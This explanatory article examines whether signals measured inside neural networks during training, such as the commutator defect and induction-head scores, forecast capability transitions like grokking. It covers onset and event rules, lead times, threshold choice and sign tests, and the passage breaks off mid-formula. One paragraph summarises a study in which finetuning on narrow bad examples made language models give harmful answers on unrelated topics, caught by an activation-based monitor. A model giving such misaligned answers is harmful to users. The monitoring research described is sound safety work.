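# Testing whether a signal in neural network training predicts a later capability transition

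## What does it mean for a training signal to predict a new capability?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the process that sets them. Some abilities appear quite suddenly during training. A network that has failed a task for thousands of steps may start to pass it within a few hundred. Researchers who measure the inside of the network during training sometimes find a quantity that began to change earlier, which they call a precursor signal. One example is the commutator defect, which Xu (2026) uses in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* to measure how much the order of two training updates matters. The event to be predicted is the step at which the capability counts as present under a stated rule. A signal can move before the event in every run examined so far and still be useless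 for forecasting it.

As a language model trains, its loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, falls smoothly, and developers can extrapolate it fairly well. Individual abilities often don't follow the loss curve. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one explanation. A network may learn many small skills abruptly but at different times, because some are much rarer in the data than others, and the sum of many small jumps looks smooth. A safety test on a half-trained model therefore gives limited assurance about the finished one. Developers would rather learn of a coming ability while the model still lacks it, as Howe (2026) argues in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*.

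Some of the abruptness comes from the scoring. A test that counts only exactly correct answers gives no credit for getting closer, so steady improvement can look like a sudden jump. Barez and colleagues accept this explanation for some reported cases but not all, because sharp changes also appear in continuous measures.

### Steps, runs and seeds

Training proceeds in steps. At each step the training program feeds the network a batch of examples, compares its predictions with the right answers, and computes the loss. It then works backwards through the network to find, for each weight, the direction of change that would lower the loss, and moves the weight a little that way. In its simplest form the update to a weight $w$ is

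$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\, g - \eta\,\lambda\, w$$

where $g$ is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. The learning rate $\eta$ is, as Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* has it, a multiplier that controls how far each weight moves. The last term is weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero with a strength set by $\lambda$. With $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 1$, common values in the small experiments described below, weight decay alone takes a tenth of a percent off each weight at every step. Those experiments mostly use a refined version of the formula that smooths and rescales $g$, but the two settings play the same roles.

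A checkpoint is a copy of a network's weights saved at one training step. Most measurements of a network's internals are made on checkpoints, often long after training has finished, so the spacing between checkpoints limits how precisely a change can be dated. In *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, Sivasankar (2026) saves a checkpoint every 100 steps for small networks. Pythia, a public family of language models, has checkpoints at the start, at each power of two up to step 512, and then only every 1,000 steps until step 143,000.

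A run is one complete training of a network, and its seed is a number that fixes the random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Two runs with identical settings but different seeds end with different weights, and they can gain the same ability at quite different training steps. Sometimes one gains it and the other never does, as Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. Researchers therefore need many seeds to separate the effect of the settings from luck. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten seeds at each of five model sizes in the Pythia family.

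Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. Training accuracy is measured on the examples the network trained on, and test accuracy on examples the researcher held back. A network with high training accuracy and low test accuracy has memorised the training examples without learning the rule behind them.

### Grokking

Accuracy on training data and accuracy on unseen data usually rise more or less together. In grokking, the network fits its training data early but generalises to unseen data only much later, often abruptly. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) introduced the term in *Grokking*, where they trained networks on small tables of arithmetic.

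One example is addition modulo 97. The network receives two numbers between 0 and 96 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 97, so 60 and 50 make 13. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 such sums. The researcher trains the network on, say, half of them and tests it on the other half, where guessing would get about 1% right. Each number enters as an arbitrary symbol, so the network starts with no information that the symbols stand for quantities or that 60 is larger than 50. Power and colleagues compare the task to a Sudoku, in which the solver works out the blank squares from the filled ones.

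In a typical run, training accuracy approaches 100% within a few hundred steps while test accuracy stays low. For perhaps thousands of steps after that, the network appears to have stopped learning, and it generalizes poorly. Then test accuracy climbs to nearly 100%. In an extreme case reported by Power and colleagues, a network trained on modular division reached near-perfect training accuracy before step 1,000 but near-perfect test accuracy only close to step one million.

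People look for precursor signals during the plateau because the weights keep changing throughout it. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how networks that had learned modular addition compute their answers. The networks represent each number as a position on a circle and add by rotating. They argue that this mechanism develops gradually while test performance is still flat, and that weight decay later removes the memorised answers.

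Grokking is also convenient because experimenters can change when it happens. Less training data delays it, and for $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, Power and colleagues saw no generalisation within their step limit at any share of training data up to 95%. Weight decay also matters a lot, though its role depends on the set-up. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay or similar regularisation, whereas Power and colleagues produced their million-step example with none. These experiments take little enough compute to repeat over many seeds, but they are unlike language model training, which uses far more data and makes far fewer passes over it.

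### Induction heads

The second example is closer to ordinary language models, which are transformers. A transformer is a network that processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, predicts the next token. Each of its layers contains several attention heads. At each position, an attention head gathers information from that position and earlier ones, giving some positions more weight than others. Heads in later layers can use the output of heads in earlier layers.

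An induction head is an attention head that copies what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the head makes B a more likely next token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. Once the name "Dursleys" has appeared, a model with induction heads gets much better at completing it. The model also gets worse at predicting the "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had always preceded "Dursley" until then.

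The copying takes two heads. When A appears a second time, the network has to find the earlier position of B, but the token B alone doesn't show that it followed A. A previous-token head in an earlier layer adds this information by attending, at every position, to the token just before and writing that token's identity into the current position. An induction head in a later layer then matches the current token against these stored identities, attends to the position that fits, and copies B into the prediction. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) divides the process into five computations. The previous-token head performs two (attend, copy) and the induction head three (read the right information, match, copy out). A network can contain several heads of each kind. The small one in *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) has two previous-token heads in its first layer and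 two induction heads in its second.

The previous-token head is a natural candidate for a precursor signal because it can form before any induction head uses it. The induction head has nothing to match against until the previous-token head has marked each token with the one before it. An ordinary one-layer transformer never develops the ability for the same reason. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) note in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* that one layer could do it only with an exponentially wider network.

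To measure an induction head, researchers feed the network a sequence of $n$ random tokens twice over. Random tokens rule out help from memorised phrases. For each token in the second copy they record how much attention the head gives to the token that followed its first occurrence, and average:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} \alpha(i,\; i-n+1)$$

Here $\alpha(i,j)$ is the attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$. A score near 1 means that nearly all of the attention goes to the positions needed for copying. The score for previous-token heads is similarly defined as the average attention to position $i-1$. In language models, the induction score jumps within a narrow window early in training, and the ability to continue repeated text improves sharply at about the same time.

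### Four claims about one run

Suppose a small transformer trains on addition modulo 97 for 10,000 steps. An internal quantity Q, which could be any candidate signal, stays near 0.1 at first and passes 0.5 at step 4,000. Test accuracy is close to 1% until about step 5,500, then reaches 98% at step 5,900 and stays there. People make four different claims based on curves like these, and often shift from one to another.

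The weakest claim is that Q and the capability change at the same time. If the researcher had saved checkpoints only every 3,000 steps, this would be the only claim the data could support, because both would be low at step 3,000 and high at step 6,000. Olsson and colleagues raise this worry about their own larger models, for which they had only 15 points in time. A signal that changes at the same time as the capability gives no advance warning. It can still be useful when testing the capability is slow or expensive, because someone watching the run could read Q instead.

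With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the researcher can make the stronger claim that Q moved 1,900 steps before the capability appeared. But the researcher can only calculate that lead after the capability has appeared. An observer who sees Q pass 0.5 at step 4,000 has no grounds yet for expecting a transition at step 5,900, or ever. Moving first doesn't make Q a predictor, since the step counter also passed 4,000 before the transition. The order does give researchers a reason to investigate Q, because whatever it measures may be part of the mechanism developing in the network.

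To predict a capability, a signal must work on runs whose outcome is still unknown, so a single run cannot show that it does. Suppose we train twenty more runs that differ only in their random seed. Q predicts whether the capability will arrive if it passes 0.5 in the runs that later grok and stays low in the runs that never do. It predicts when the capability will arrive if runs that cross 0.5 earlier also grok earlier. For example, a run that crosses at step 3,000 might grok at about step 4,400, and one that crosses at step 5,000 might grok at about step 7,400. A signal can predict one and not the other. It might rise in every run, including those that never grok, and still predict when the others will. The size of the rise could be informative as well as its timing. If Q predicts timing, an observer who sees it cross 0.5 at step 4,000 can forecast grokking around step 5,900 and save checkpoints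 more often, prepare safety tests, or pause the run before the capability arrives. Other people can then score the forecast against what happens.

A forecast doesn't need a signal from inside the network. Aoyama and colleagues use the batch size and the length of text the model reads at once, both known before training starts, to estimate when induction heads will form. But their formula predicts the same time for every run that shares those settings. Howe replies that a precursor signal is useful for predicting the remaining variation, between runs that differ only in their random seed.

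The last claim is that changing Q changes the outcome. To test it, the researcher goes back to the checkpoint at step 3,900 and continues training twice, once normally and once with Q held down. If the second continuation groks later than the first or not at all, Q may be part of the cause, provided that holding it down did not damage something else. Someone who knew this could use Q to delay the capability or try to speed it up, as well as to predict it.

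Neither prediction nor causation implies the other. Q might forecast grokking perfectly because both depend on a third factor, in which case forcing Q down would not affect grokking. Weight decay clearly affects grokking in the networks of Nanda and colleagues, but if twenty runs all use the same weight decay, its value can't distinguish the runs that grok early from those that grok late. The phrase "progress measure" blurs this distinction a little, because Nanda and colleagues use it for quantities that "precede and are causally linked to" an abrupt change. These two claims need different kinds of evidence.

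Deleting an induction head from a finished network is a causal experiment, but it only tests whether the network relies on that head now. Barez and colleagues point out that it doesn't show whether the head's formation brought about the ability. To test that, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture before training so that each head could directly blend in information from the previous token, which makes induction possible even in a single layer. They then checked whether this also changed when the ability appeared.

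## How are a signal's onset and its lead time measured?

A training run produces one curve for the signal and another for test accuracy. The researcher chooses a point on each curve, and the lead time is the training time between them. The commutator defect is a useful example because Xu states a rule for choosing each point and later applied similar rules to other tasks, so we can see how much the lead time changes when one rule changes.

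### The commutator defect

Take a network's current weights $\theta$ and draw two random batches of training examples, A and B. Make one plain gradient step on A and then, from wherever that leads, a step on B. Go back to $\theta$ and make the steps in the opposite order. The end points are

$$\theta_{AB} = \theta - \eta\, g_A(\theta) - \eta\, g_B\big(\theta - \eta\, g_A(\theta)\big)$$

$$\theta_{BA} = \theta - \eta\, g_B(\theta) - \eta\, g_A\big(\theta - \eta\, g_B(\theta)\big)$$

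where $g_A(\theta)$ is the slope of the loss on batch A at weights $\theta$. The step size $\eta$ is 0.001, whatever learning rate the run itself uses. To get the defect, Xu divides the distance between the end points by the product of the lengths of the two first steps:

$$D = \frac{\lVert \theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \rVert}{\lVert \eta\, g_A \rVert \cdot \lVert \eta\, g_B \rVert}$$

If the loss had the same slope everywhere, the order of the steps wouldn't matter and $D$ would be zero. Xu compares a curved loss to the surface of a sphere, where walking east and then north ends somewhere different from walking north and then east. For small steps, the distance between the endpoints is roughly $\eta^2 \lVert H_B\, g_A - H_A\, g_B \rVert$, where $H_A$ and $H_B$ hold the second derivatives (the curvature) of the loss on each batch. The $\eta^2$ cancels against the denominator, so $D$ hardly depends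 on the step size.

$D$ can change with the lengths of the first steps even when the curvature stays the same, as a network with a single weight $w$ shows. Let the loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$ on batch A and $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2$ on batch B, and let $\eta$ be 0.1. Starting from $w = 3$, A then B leads to 2.52, and B then A leads to 2.53. The end points differ by 0.01 and the first steps are 0.2 and 0.3 long, so $D$ is about 0.17. Starting from $w = 1.2$, the end points also differ by 0.01, but the first steps are 0.02 and 0.12 long, so $D$ is about 4.2, which is 25 times as large.

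The defect can rise because curvature grows or because gradients shrink, and gradients usually shrink as a network fits its training data. Xu calls the defect a proxy for curvature, but a rise in the defect alone does not show that curvature has grown.

The value also depends on which batches the program draws, so Xu takes the median over nine pairs of batches in the first paper and over five in the later one. Each pair requires four forward-backward passes through the network, so in the later paper Xu measures the value only every 100 to 500 steps.

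### From the curve to a lead time

Xu defines the onset as the first step at which the defect exceeds both ten times its early baseline and an absolute floor of 20. The baseline $b$ is the median of the run's first three measurements, so the condition is

$$D(t) > \max(10\,b,\; 20)$$

If the baseline is 5, the defect has to pass 50. Without the floor, a baseline of 0.5 would lower that threshold to 5, which a little early noise might exceed. The floor sets the threshold whenever the baseline is below 2.

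The lead time is the event step minus the onset step, and the lead fraction is the lead time divided by the event step:

$$\Delta t = t_{\text{event}} - t_{\text{onset}}, \qquad \text{lead fraction} = \frac{\Delta t}{t_{\text{event}}}$$

In the modular arithmetic experiments at a learning rate of 0.001, the signal's onset came 600 to 1,600 steps before the transition in all 12 runs that grokked.

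In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) applies the same onset rule to two other tasks. In the Dyck task, a network reads a string of 24 brackets and gives the number of brackets still open at each position. Xu trains it on 50 strings and tests it on 5,000. In the SCAN task, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck run with seed 42 and a learning rate of 0.001, the onset is at step 200 and the event is at step 2,900, so the lead time is 2,700 steps and the lead fraction is 93%.

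The lead fraction makes slow and fast runs comparable. Xu's slowest SCAN run has a lead of 112,000 steps, compared with 2,700 for the Dyck run, but the lead fractions are close, at 97% and 93%. Xu also fits a power law to the way lead time grows with the event step. A high fraction is less impressive than it looks, because the fraction equals one minus the onset step divided by the event step, and so is close to 100% whenever the onset comes early in a long run. Any quantity that reliably changes by step 200 would have a lead fraction of 93% on the Dyck run.

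The average lead time also depends on which runs are included. In one of the twelve SCAN runs that grokked, the defect never met the onset rule. That run has no lead time, so Xu leaves it out of the averages. Howe counts such a run as a miss and scores an alarm as zero if it comes after the event. The misses matter as well as the average over the successes to someone who wants to rely on the signal.

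### Choosing the threshold

A relative threshold, such as ten times the baseline, adapts to runs whose signals have different natural scales. An absolute threshold is simpler because it is the same for every run, but it can fail badly when the scale changes. In Xu's modular arithmetic experiments, the defect peaked at about 10,000 at low learning rates and at only about 20 to 60 at high ones. An absolute threshold of 20 is negligible at the low rates but close to the peak at the high ones, where the measured onset may come late, or never, for reasons that have little to do with how the network is learning.

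A relative threshold is only as reliable as its baseline. On Dyck at a learning rate of 0.001, Xu measured the defect every 100 steps and found the onset at step 200 for all three seeds. Step 200 is also one of the three measurements that set the baseline. Using their median keeps a single high value from distorting the baseline, but the rule can hardly date the onset of a rising signal any earlier than step 200. The three identical onsets may therefore partly reflect the measurement schedule.

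The choice of alarm threshold can change the lead time by hundreds of steps. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, track the probabilities that a network gives to the right answers on 100 fixed training examples. They fit a simple linear model to the recent changes in these probabilities and use the model's error as the signal. A threshold of five times the run's baseline gave a median lead of 1,774 steps on new seeds. Requiring ten times the baseline for two measurement windows in a row reduced the median to 1,068 steps, but also produced fewer false alarms. The 1,068-step median is based on four runs and has a 95% interval of 142 to 2,426 steps.

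Wang and colleagues fixed the stricter rule in advance as a rule of thumb. Researchers who pick a threshold after looking at the curves can easily, even unintentionally, choose one that makes the lead look good. Yang (2026) acknowledges this in *Feature Lottery?*. Yang trained image networks for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) and tracked a ratio that indicates whether a network's internal states are ready to split into clusters. With one stabilising ingredient removed, the ratio diverged from that of a healthy run at epoch 2, but the accuracy of the clusters did not diverge until epoch 10.

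The eight-epoch lead depends on the thresholds used to define a departure. Yang used half a unit on a logarithmic scale for the ratio and 5% for the accuracy, and describes both thresholds as "heuristic, chosen post-hoc". Each condition had only one seed, so we can't tell how often two healthy runs would drift half a unit apart by chance. The experiment is a reason to run more seeds, but I wouldn't quote eight epochs as a warning time.

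### When does the capability count as present?

Dating the event also requires a rule, and researchers on grokking don't agree on one. Xu's first paper measures lead times to the first step at which test accuracy reaches 90%, because no run of the operations that failed to grok got above 78%. Sivasankar uses 95%. Xu's later paper mainly uses 98% at three evaluations in a row, Wang and colleagues use the first crossing of 99%, and Yang counts anything above 50% as grokking. These rules can give different steps for the same run, because accuracy often takes more than one evaluation interval to rise from 1% to 100%.

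Xu's later paper happens to contain a direct comparison. One table of Dyck runs uses the sustained 98% rule, and another uses the first crossing of 95%. Both cover the same three seeds at a learning rate of 0.001:

| Seed | Onset | Event, first at 95% | Lead | Event, 98% three times in a row | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 200 | 600 | 400 | 2,900 | 2,700 |
| 137 | 200 | 1,400 | 1,200 | 4,400 | 4,200 |
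| 2024 | 200 | 1,000 | 800 | 7,500 | 7,300 |

The onset is the same under both rules, but seed 42's lead is almost seven times as long under the stricter one. The slowest run to grok also changes, from seed 137 under the 95% rule to seed 2024 under the 98% rule. The order changes on SCAN too, at a learning rate of 0.0001, where seed 2024 comes first of three under one rule (step 2,500) and last under the other (step 7,200). A signal that correctly predicts the order in which runs grok under one rule must therefore get part of the order wrong under the other.

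Xu uses the same series of defect measurements for both tables, but doesn't state that both accuracy records come from the same training run of each network. If they don't, some of the gap could come from differences between runs, which can be large. In another experiment in the paper, three unmodified SCAN networks at the same learning rate took about 9,500 to 17,500 steps to grok, against 6,500 to 7,200 in the main table. The two Dyck rules also differ both in level and in whether they require three evaluations in a row, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributes.

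A different Dyck run isolates the second of these. At a learning rate of 0.01, accuracy swings back and forth across the 98% line 80 to 87 times during training. With seed 42, the network first reaches 98% at step 900 but doesn't do so in three consecutive evaluations until step 11,900. The defect onset is also at step 900, so the lead is zero if the transition is dated by the first crossing and 11,000 steps if the crossing must be sustained.

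Both answers are valid. By step 900 the network can do the task at least some of the time, but it takes another 11,000 steps to do it reliably. The earlier step probably matters more to someone worried about a dangerous ability, and the later one to someone who plans to use the ability. A lead time is hard to interpret without its event rule, and lead times based on different rules aren't directly comparable.

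The same accuracy percentage can reflect different levels of skill. Xu scores each position separately on Dyck, while a SCAN output counts as correct only if the whole sequence is correct. If a network got 98% of Dyck positions right and its errors were random, it would get every position right in about 62% of the 24-bracket strings.

### Fractions of a run's own maximum

Some abilities have no natural scale from 0 to 100%. Howe measures copying in language models by how much better the model predicts a random sequence the second time it appears. This advantage is measured in nats, and 2 nats means that the model gives the right token about seven times as much probability as it did the first time. Howe tried dating the event to the point where a run reaches half of its own maximum, a rule that adapts to models that end up at different levels. The rule failed twice, first in grokking runs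 and then in the public Pythia models.

In the Pythia case, one unusually high value late in training was enough to move the event. Suppose a model's advantage climbs to 10 nats around step 1,000 and stays there. Half of the maximum is 5 nats, so the event is correctly placed near step 1,000. If a single evaluation at step 100,000 then gives 24 nats, half of the maximum becomes 12 and the event moves to step 100,000, even though the early learning is the same.

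The rule would be a poor one even without outliers. An observer can't apply it during training, because a run's maximum isn't known until the run ends. A run that never learns to copy also has a maximum, so some small fluctuation will pass half of it and count as the arrival of the ability. For the networks trained in that study, Howe switched to an absolute rule that requires an advantage of at least 2 nats at two evaluations in a row. This still dates only the arrival of copying and doesn't show whether it lasts. In the smallest Pythia model, the score of the best induction head later fell from 0.93 to 0.36.

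### The spacing of measurements

The recorded onset and the recorded event can each be late by almost a full measurement interval. If a researcher measures the signal every 100 steps and accuracy every 500, a recorded lead of 600 steps could be a true lead of just over 100 to just under 700. This range assumes that the signal and accuracy each cross their threshold only once, because a signal that fluctuates around its threshold can cross it and return between measurements.

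Checkpoint spacing limits the measurement of lead time most in public language models, because outsiders have only the checkpoints the developer released. Howe examined OLMo-2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. After 1 billion training tokens, the previous-token head had formed but the model could not yet copy. The first checkpoint that showed copying was at 21 billion tokens. The order is clear enough, but the lead could be anywhere from a small fraction of that 20-billion-token gap to nearly all of it.

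Widely spaced checkpoints also produce ties, where the alarm and the transition first appear at the same checkpoint. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) further trained language models on narrow sets of bad examples, such as risky financial advice. This kind of training can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated topics too. They checked each model every ten steps, at 13 checkpoints per run, and counted a checkpoint as dangerous when more than 6% of the scored answers were misaligned. Their monitor, which reads the model's internal activity, raised an alarm at or before the first dangerous checkpoint in 20 of 24 runs. These include any ties, which have a lead of zero.

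Retraining with more frequent checkpoints can refine the timing of an event only if the second run follows the first exactly. Xu retrained one SCAN network with the same seed to get a checkpoint every 100 steps, and the event moved from step 2,500 to step 3,000. Adding checkpoints to an unchanged run cannot make the first recorded crossing later, so if Xu used the same event rule both times, the network must have trained somewhat differently the second time. It is safer to choose the checkpoint spacing before training starts.

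### Fair thresholds for two signals

Comparing two signals introduces another source of error, because the one with the easier threshold will tend to appear first. Sivasankar's study of synchronisation shows how to check for this. Synchronisation is the degree to which the units in one layer of a network (the individual numbers that the layer computes) share a common pattern. For multiplication modulo a prime, Sivasankar averages each unit's activity over all inputs that have the same answer, which gives one value per answer. Sivasankar then lists each unit's values in some order, finds the wave that fits them best, and counts how many units share the most common wave. On the resulting score, 0 is about what chance would produce, and 1 means that all the units share the same wave.

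A signal's measured onset can depend on the order in which the possible answers are listed. Multiplication looks irregular when the answers are listed as 1, 2, 3 and so on. If they are listed as successive powers of a suitable number (modulo 7, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5), multiplying two answers amounts to adding their positions in the list, and what the network has learned shows up as a simple wave. Sivasankar scored the same activity in power order, in natural order and in random orders, with a threshold of 0.50 for each. The score in power order reached the threshold first in all 60 networks, across three primes.

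When the score had to stay above 0.50 for 500 steps, the power order still came first in 59 of the 60, but its mean lead over grokking fell from 1,745 steps to 1,237 for multiplication modulo 97, and from 890 to 405 for modulo 113. Sivasankar dates a held onset from the start of the 500 steps, but someone watching the run could confirm it only at the end. For modulo 113, that confirmation would on average come after the network had grokked.

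To tell whether 0.50 is an equally hard target in every order, one needs to know what a network scores before it has learned anything. An easy way to estimate this is to feed random noise into the formula. On a task built from the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, 95% of the noise samples scored below 0.08, but 95% of the 200 untrained networks that Sivasankar tested scored below 0.40. With a threshold of, say, 0.10 based on the noise, a researcher would have found "synchronisation" in the average untrained network, which scored 0.20. Sivasankar suspects that averaging over inputs with the same answer creates some structure by itself, but didn't test this.

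Untrained networks score higher in some orders than in others. Modulo 97, their 95% level was 0.24 in the power order and 0.05 in the natural order. To reach a shared threshold of 0.50 from those levels, the score has to rise by 0.26 in the power order and 0.45 in the natural order, so the power order has an advantage unrelated to training.

The equal-rise check removes this advantage by setting each order's threshold at its untrained 95% level plus the same fixed rise. With a rise of 0.26, the thresholds modulo 97 are 0.50 for the power order and 0.31 for the natural order. Sivasankar repeated the comparison with five rises between 0.10 and 0.35, and the power order still came first in at least 16 of 20 networks for every prime.

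An equal rise isn't perfectly neutral either, because even a perfectly organised layer scores only about 0.35 to 0.40 in the wrong orders. The larger rises therefore set thresholds for those orders close to their maximum scores. The smaller rises are a more convincing test, and the result holds there too. Sivasankar chose this check after seeing the first results, which makes it weaker than one planned in advance, but it could have refuted the finding.

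The definition of onset changed the result for one task, in which the network combines two movements from D16, the group of 16 rotations and 16 reflections of a regular 16-sided polygon, into a single equivalent movement. With a fixed threshold, the score based on the group's own structure came before the score in random orders in 18 networks and after it in one. However, untrained networks reached 0.36 on the first score, at the 95% level, and no more than 0.10 on the second. When onset was defined by an equal rise in both scores, the first score no longer had an advantage. It came first in 7 to 11 comparisons and second in 7 to 11, depending on the size of the rise. Part of the reason may be that this score ignores some of the patterns available in D16, and the trained networks had put about half of their structure into those patterns.

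## What does a sign test on the order of events show?

Once every run has an onset step and an event step, the simplest analysis is to count the runs in which the onset came first. A sign test compares that count with the number of heads in the same number of fair coin tosses. If the onset came first in all 12 runs, for example, the test gives the chance of getting 12 heads in 12 tosses.

In an early sign test, John Arbuthnot found in 1710 that more boys than girls had been born in London in each of 82 years. If either sex were equally likely to be ahead in a given year, the chance of this would be 1 in $2^{82}$, and Arbuthnot took the result as evidence of divine providence. The calculation ruled out equal chances, but it gave no reason to prefer providence to any other explanation, such as a slightly higher chance of a boy at each birth. A sign test on training runs can likewise rule out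 that the signal and the transition are equally likely to come first, but people can make Arbuthnot's mistake and take the result as evidence for a particular explanation of the order.

### The coin-toss calculation

The hypothesis that a test tries to reject is its null hypothesis. Here it is that the onset and the event are equally likely to come first in each run, and that the order in one run has no bearing on the order in another. If the onset came first in $k$ of $n$ runs, the one-sided p-value is the chance of getting at least $k$ heads in $n$ tosses:

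$$p = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}$$

Twelve coin tosses have 4,096 possible outcomes, and only one is all heads, so 12 out of 12 gives $p = 1/4096$, or about 0.00024. Thirteen outcomes have at least 11 heads, so 11 out of 12 gives $p = 0.0032$. For 9 out of 12, $p$ is 0.073, which is above the conventional cut-off of 0.05.

A one-sided p-value is appropriate if the researcher claimed in advance that the signal leads. A researcher who would also have reported that the event leads should use a two-sided p-value, which also counts the sequences with too many tails. Because the coin is fair, the two-sided p-value is double the one-sided value, or 0.00049 for 12 out of 12.

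The test uses the sign of each difference and ignores its size (Dixon and Mood, *The Statistical Sign Test*, 1946). One run with an unusually large lead therefore can't distort the result. But a lead of one step counts as much as a lead of 1,600, so even a very small p-value doesn't guarantee a useful warning time.

### Ties and missing onsets

In some runs the onset and the event tie. A university workbook, *The sign test for paired data*, gives two ways to handle ties, which are to drop them or to count them in favour of the null hypothesis. Suppose the signal comes first in 8 of 12 runs and ties in the other 4. Dropping the ties gives 8 out of 8 and $p = 0.004$, while counting them for the null gives 8 out of 12 and $p = 0.19$.

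Dropping ties is common, but statistics notes from the University of Minnesota call it "honest cheating". In their example, 21 of 25 differences are positive, which gives a p-value of 0.00046. Adding a million tied pairs would not change that p-value, even though the two conditions would then almost always give the same result. A signal that ties with the transition gives no warning, so I'd count ties against the claim that the signal leads.

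A run in which the signal never meets its threshold has no onset to compare. Sivasankar leaves such runs out when comparing a signal with grokking, but counts them as losses when comparing two signals with each other. The choice makes little difference if only one run lacks an onset, as in the SCAN experiments. It matters a lot if a signal appears in only 5 of 20 runs and precedes the transition in all 5. Leaving out the other 15 runs gives a p-value of 0.03, even though the signal gave no warning in any of them.

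### Twelve out of twelve

Xu applied the sign test to the commutator defect in networks that learned arithmetic modulo 97. The networks grokked four operations: addition, subtraction, multiplication and $a^2 + b^2$. Xu used three seeds for each operation, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. The event was the first step at which test accuracy reached 90%.

The onset came first in all 12 runs, by 600 to 1,600 steps (1,117 on average). The longest lead was in a subtraction run, where the defect met its threshold at step 2,000 and the network grokked at step 3,600. Xu reports a one-sided p-value of $2^{-12}$, the 0.00024 calculated above.

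This is good evidence against the two orders being equally likely, but it doesn't reject the hypothesis that matters for forecasting, which is that the onset carries no information about the event. An alarm set to go off at step 200 in every run would also come first 12 times out of 12, with the same p-value, because the four operations grok at about steps 2,900, 3,400, 2,600 and 1,900 on average. Its average lead would be about 2,500 steps, more than twice that of the defect, but it would indicate only that training had reached step 200.

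A fair coin is also an odd standard for judging whether an onset comes before an event. Xu's training procedure stops a run once test accuracy has exceeded 98% at three evaluations in a row, which leaves little time for a signal to appear after the event. Suppose a run reaches the event, 90% test accuracy, at step 2,900 and stops at step 3,100. An irrelevant quantity that crosses its threshold at a random step during the run would come before the event 94% of the time. It would come first in all of 12 such runs about 45% of the time, compared with 0.02% for a fair coin.

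The Minnesota notes state that "rejecting a null hypothesis of no scientific interest whatsoever is worthless." That is a little too harsh here. The order is worth checking because if the defect had risen after grokking in half the runs, nobody would need to consider it further as a warning signal. But passing this check is only a minimal requirement for a warning signal.

### How many independent runs are there?

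Twelve training runs count as twelve coin tosses only if they are independent. Independence is the sign test's only requirement, according to *One sample sign tests*, a guide from CRAN, the software archive for the R statistics language. Colgate University's *Sign Test* adds that the observations should be representative of the population of interest. For training runs, the two conditions are connected, because whether the runs count as independent depends on the population the researcher wants to generalise to.

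The three seeds of each operation share the task, the architecture and all the settings, and they behave alike. In one set of Xu's measurements, the subtraction runs all grokked between steps 3,300 and 3,700, and the runs on $a^2 + b^2$ between steps 2,000 and 2,500. It is reasonable to treat the 12 runs as 12 coin tosses if the claim is about new seeds of these same four operations. For a claim about untested operations, there may be only four tosses, because the operation may determine the order of events, and the second and third seeds would then repeat the first result. Four heads out of four gives a one-sided p-value of $2^{-4} = 0.0625$, or 0.125 two-sided.

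Adding tasks helps with this, but adding seeds doesn't. A hundred seeds per operation could bring the nominal p-value down to $2^{-400}$, but there would still be only four operations. The onset also came first in every Dyck and SCAN run in which Xu detected one, and counting those as two more tasks gives six out of six, with a one-sided p-value of 0.016. That calculation still treats the four arithmetic operations as independent draws, although they share one architecture and one way of presenting the numbers.

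### Comparing two readings of the same networks

The sign test works much better when it compares two things of the same kind. In a textbook example from *The sign test for paired data*, engineers fit two braking systems to each of ten cars, and one system stops nine of the cars in a shorter distance. If the systems were equally good, swapping their labels would change nothing, so each would have an even chance of stopping any given car in the shorter distance. Two ways of reading the same network can be interchangeable in this way, but an onset and a grokking step are not.

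Sivasankar used the test on $S_5$, a task in which a network combines two rearrangements of five objects into one. Sivasankar computed the synchronisation score once with patterns from the mathematical structure of the rearrangements, and once with ordinary waves along the list of all 120 rearrangements, in the order the dataset happened to use. Both scores came from the same activity in the same 20 networks at the same checkpoints, and each had to stay above 0.50 for 500 steps.

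The structure-based score came first in 19 of 20 networks and tied in the other. Sivasankar dropped the tie, which gives a two-sided p-value of $2 \times 2^{-19}$, or $3.8 \times 10^{-6}$. Counting the tie against the structure-based score raises the p-value only to about $4 \times 10^{-5}$. Both scores for a network come from the same run, so a slow run or one that stopped early can't explain why one score came before the other.

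The equal-rise check weakens this result. With a required rise of 0.10, the split shrank to 12 against 8, and a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven half the time. The split was 17 to 3 with a required rise of 0.15, and 19 to 1 with 0.20. So the structure-based score seems to rise first, but how clearly depends on the size of the required rise. The result shows which reading picks up the structure earlier, but it doesn't predict when a network will grok.

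### Does an earlier onset mean an earlier event?

To test whether a signal predicts timing, take several runs that differ only in their seed. Rank them from earliest to latest onset, and again from earliest to latest event. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two rankings agree. If no two runs tie, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

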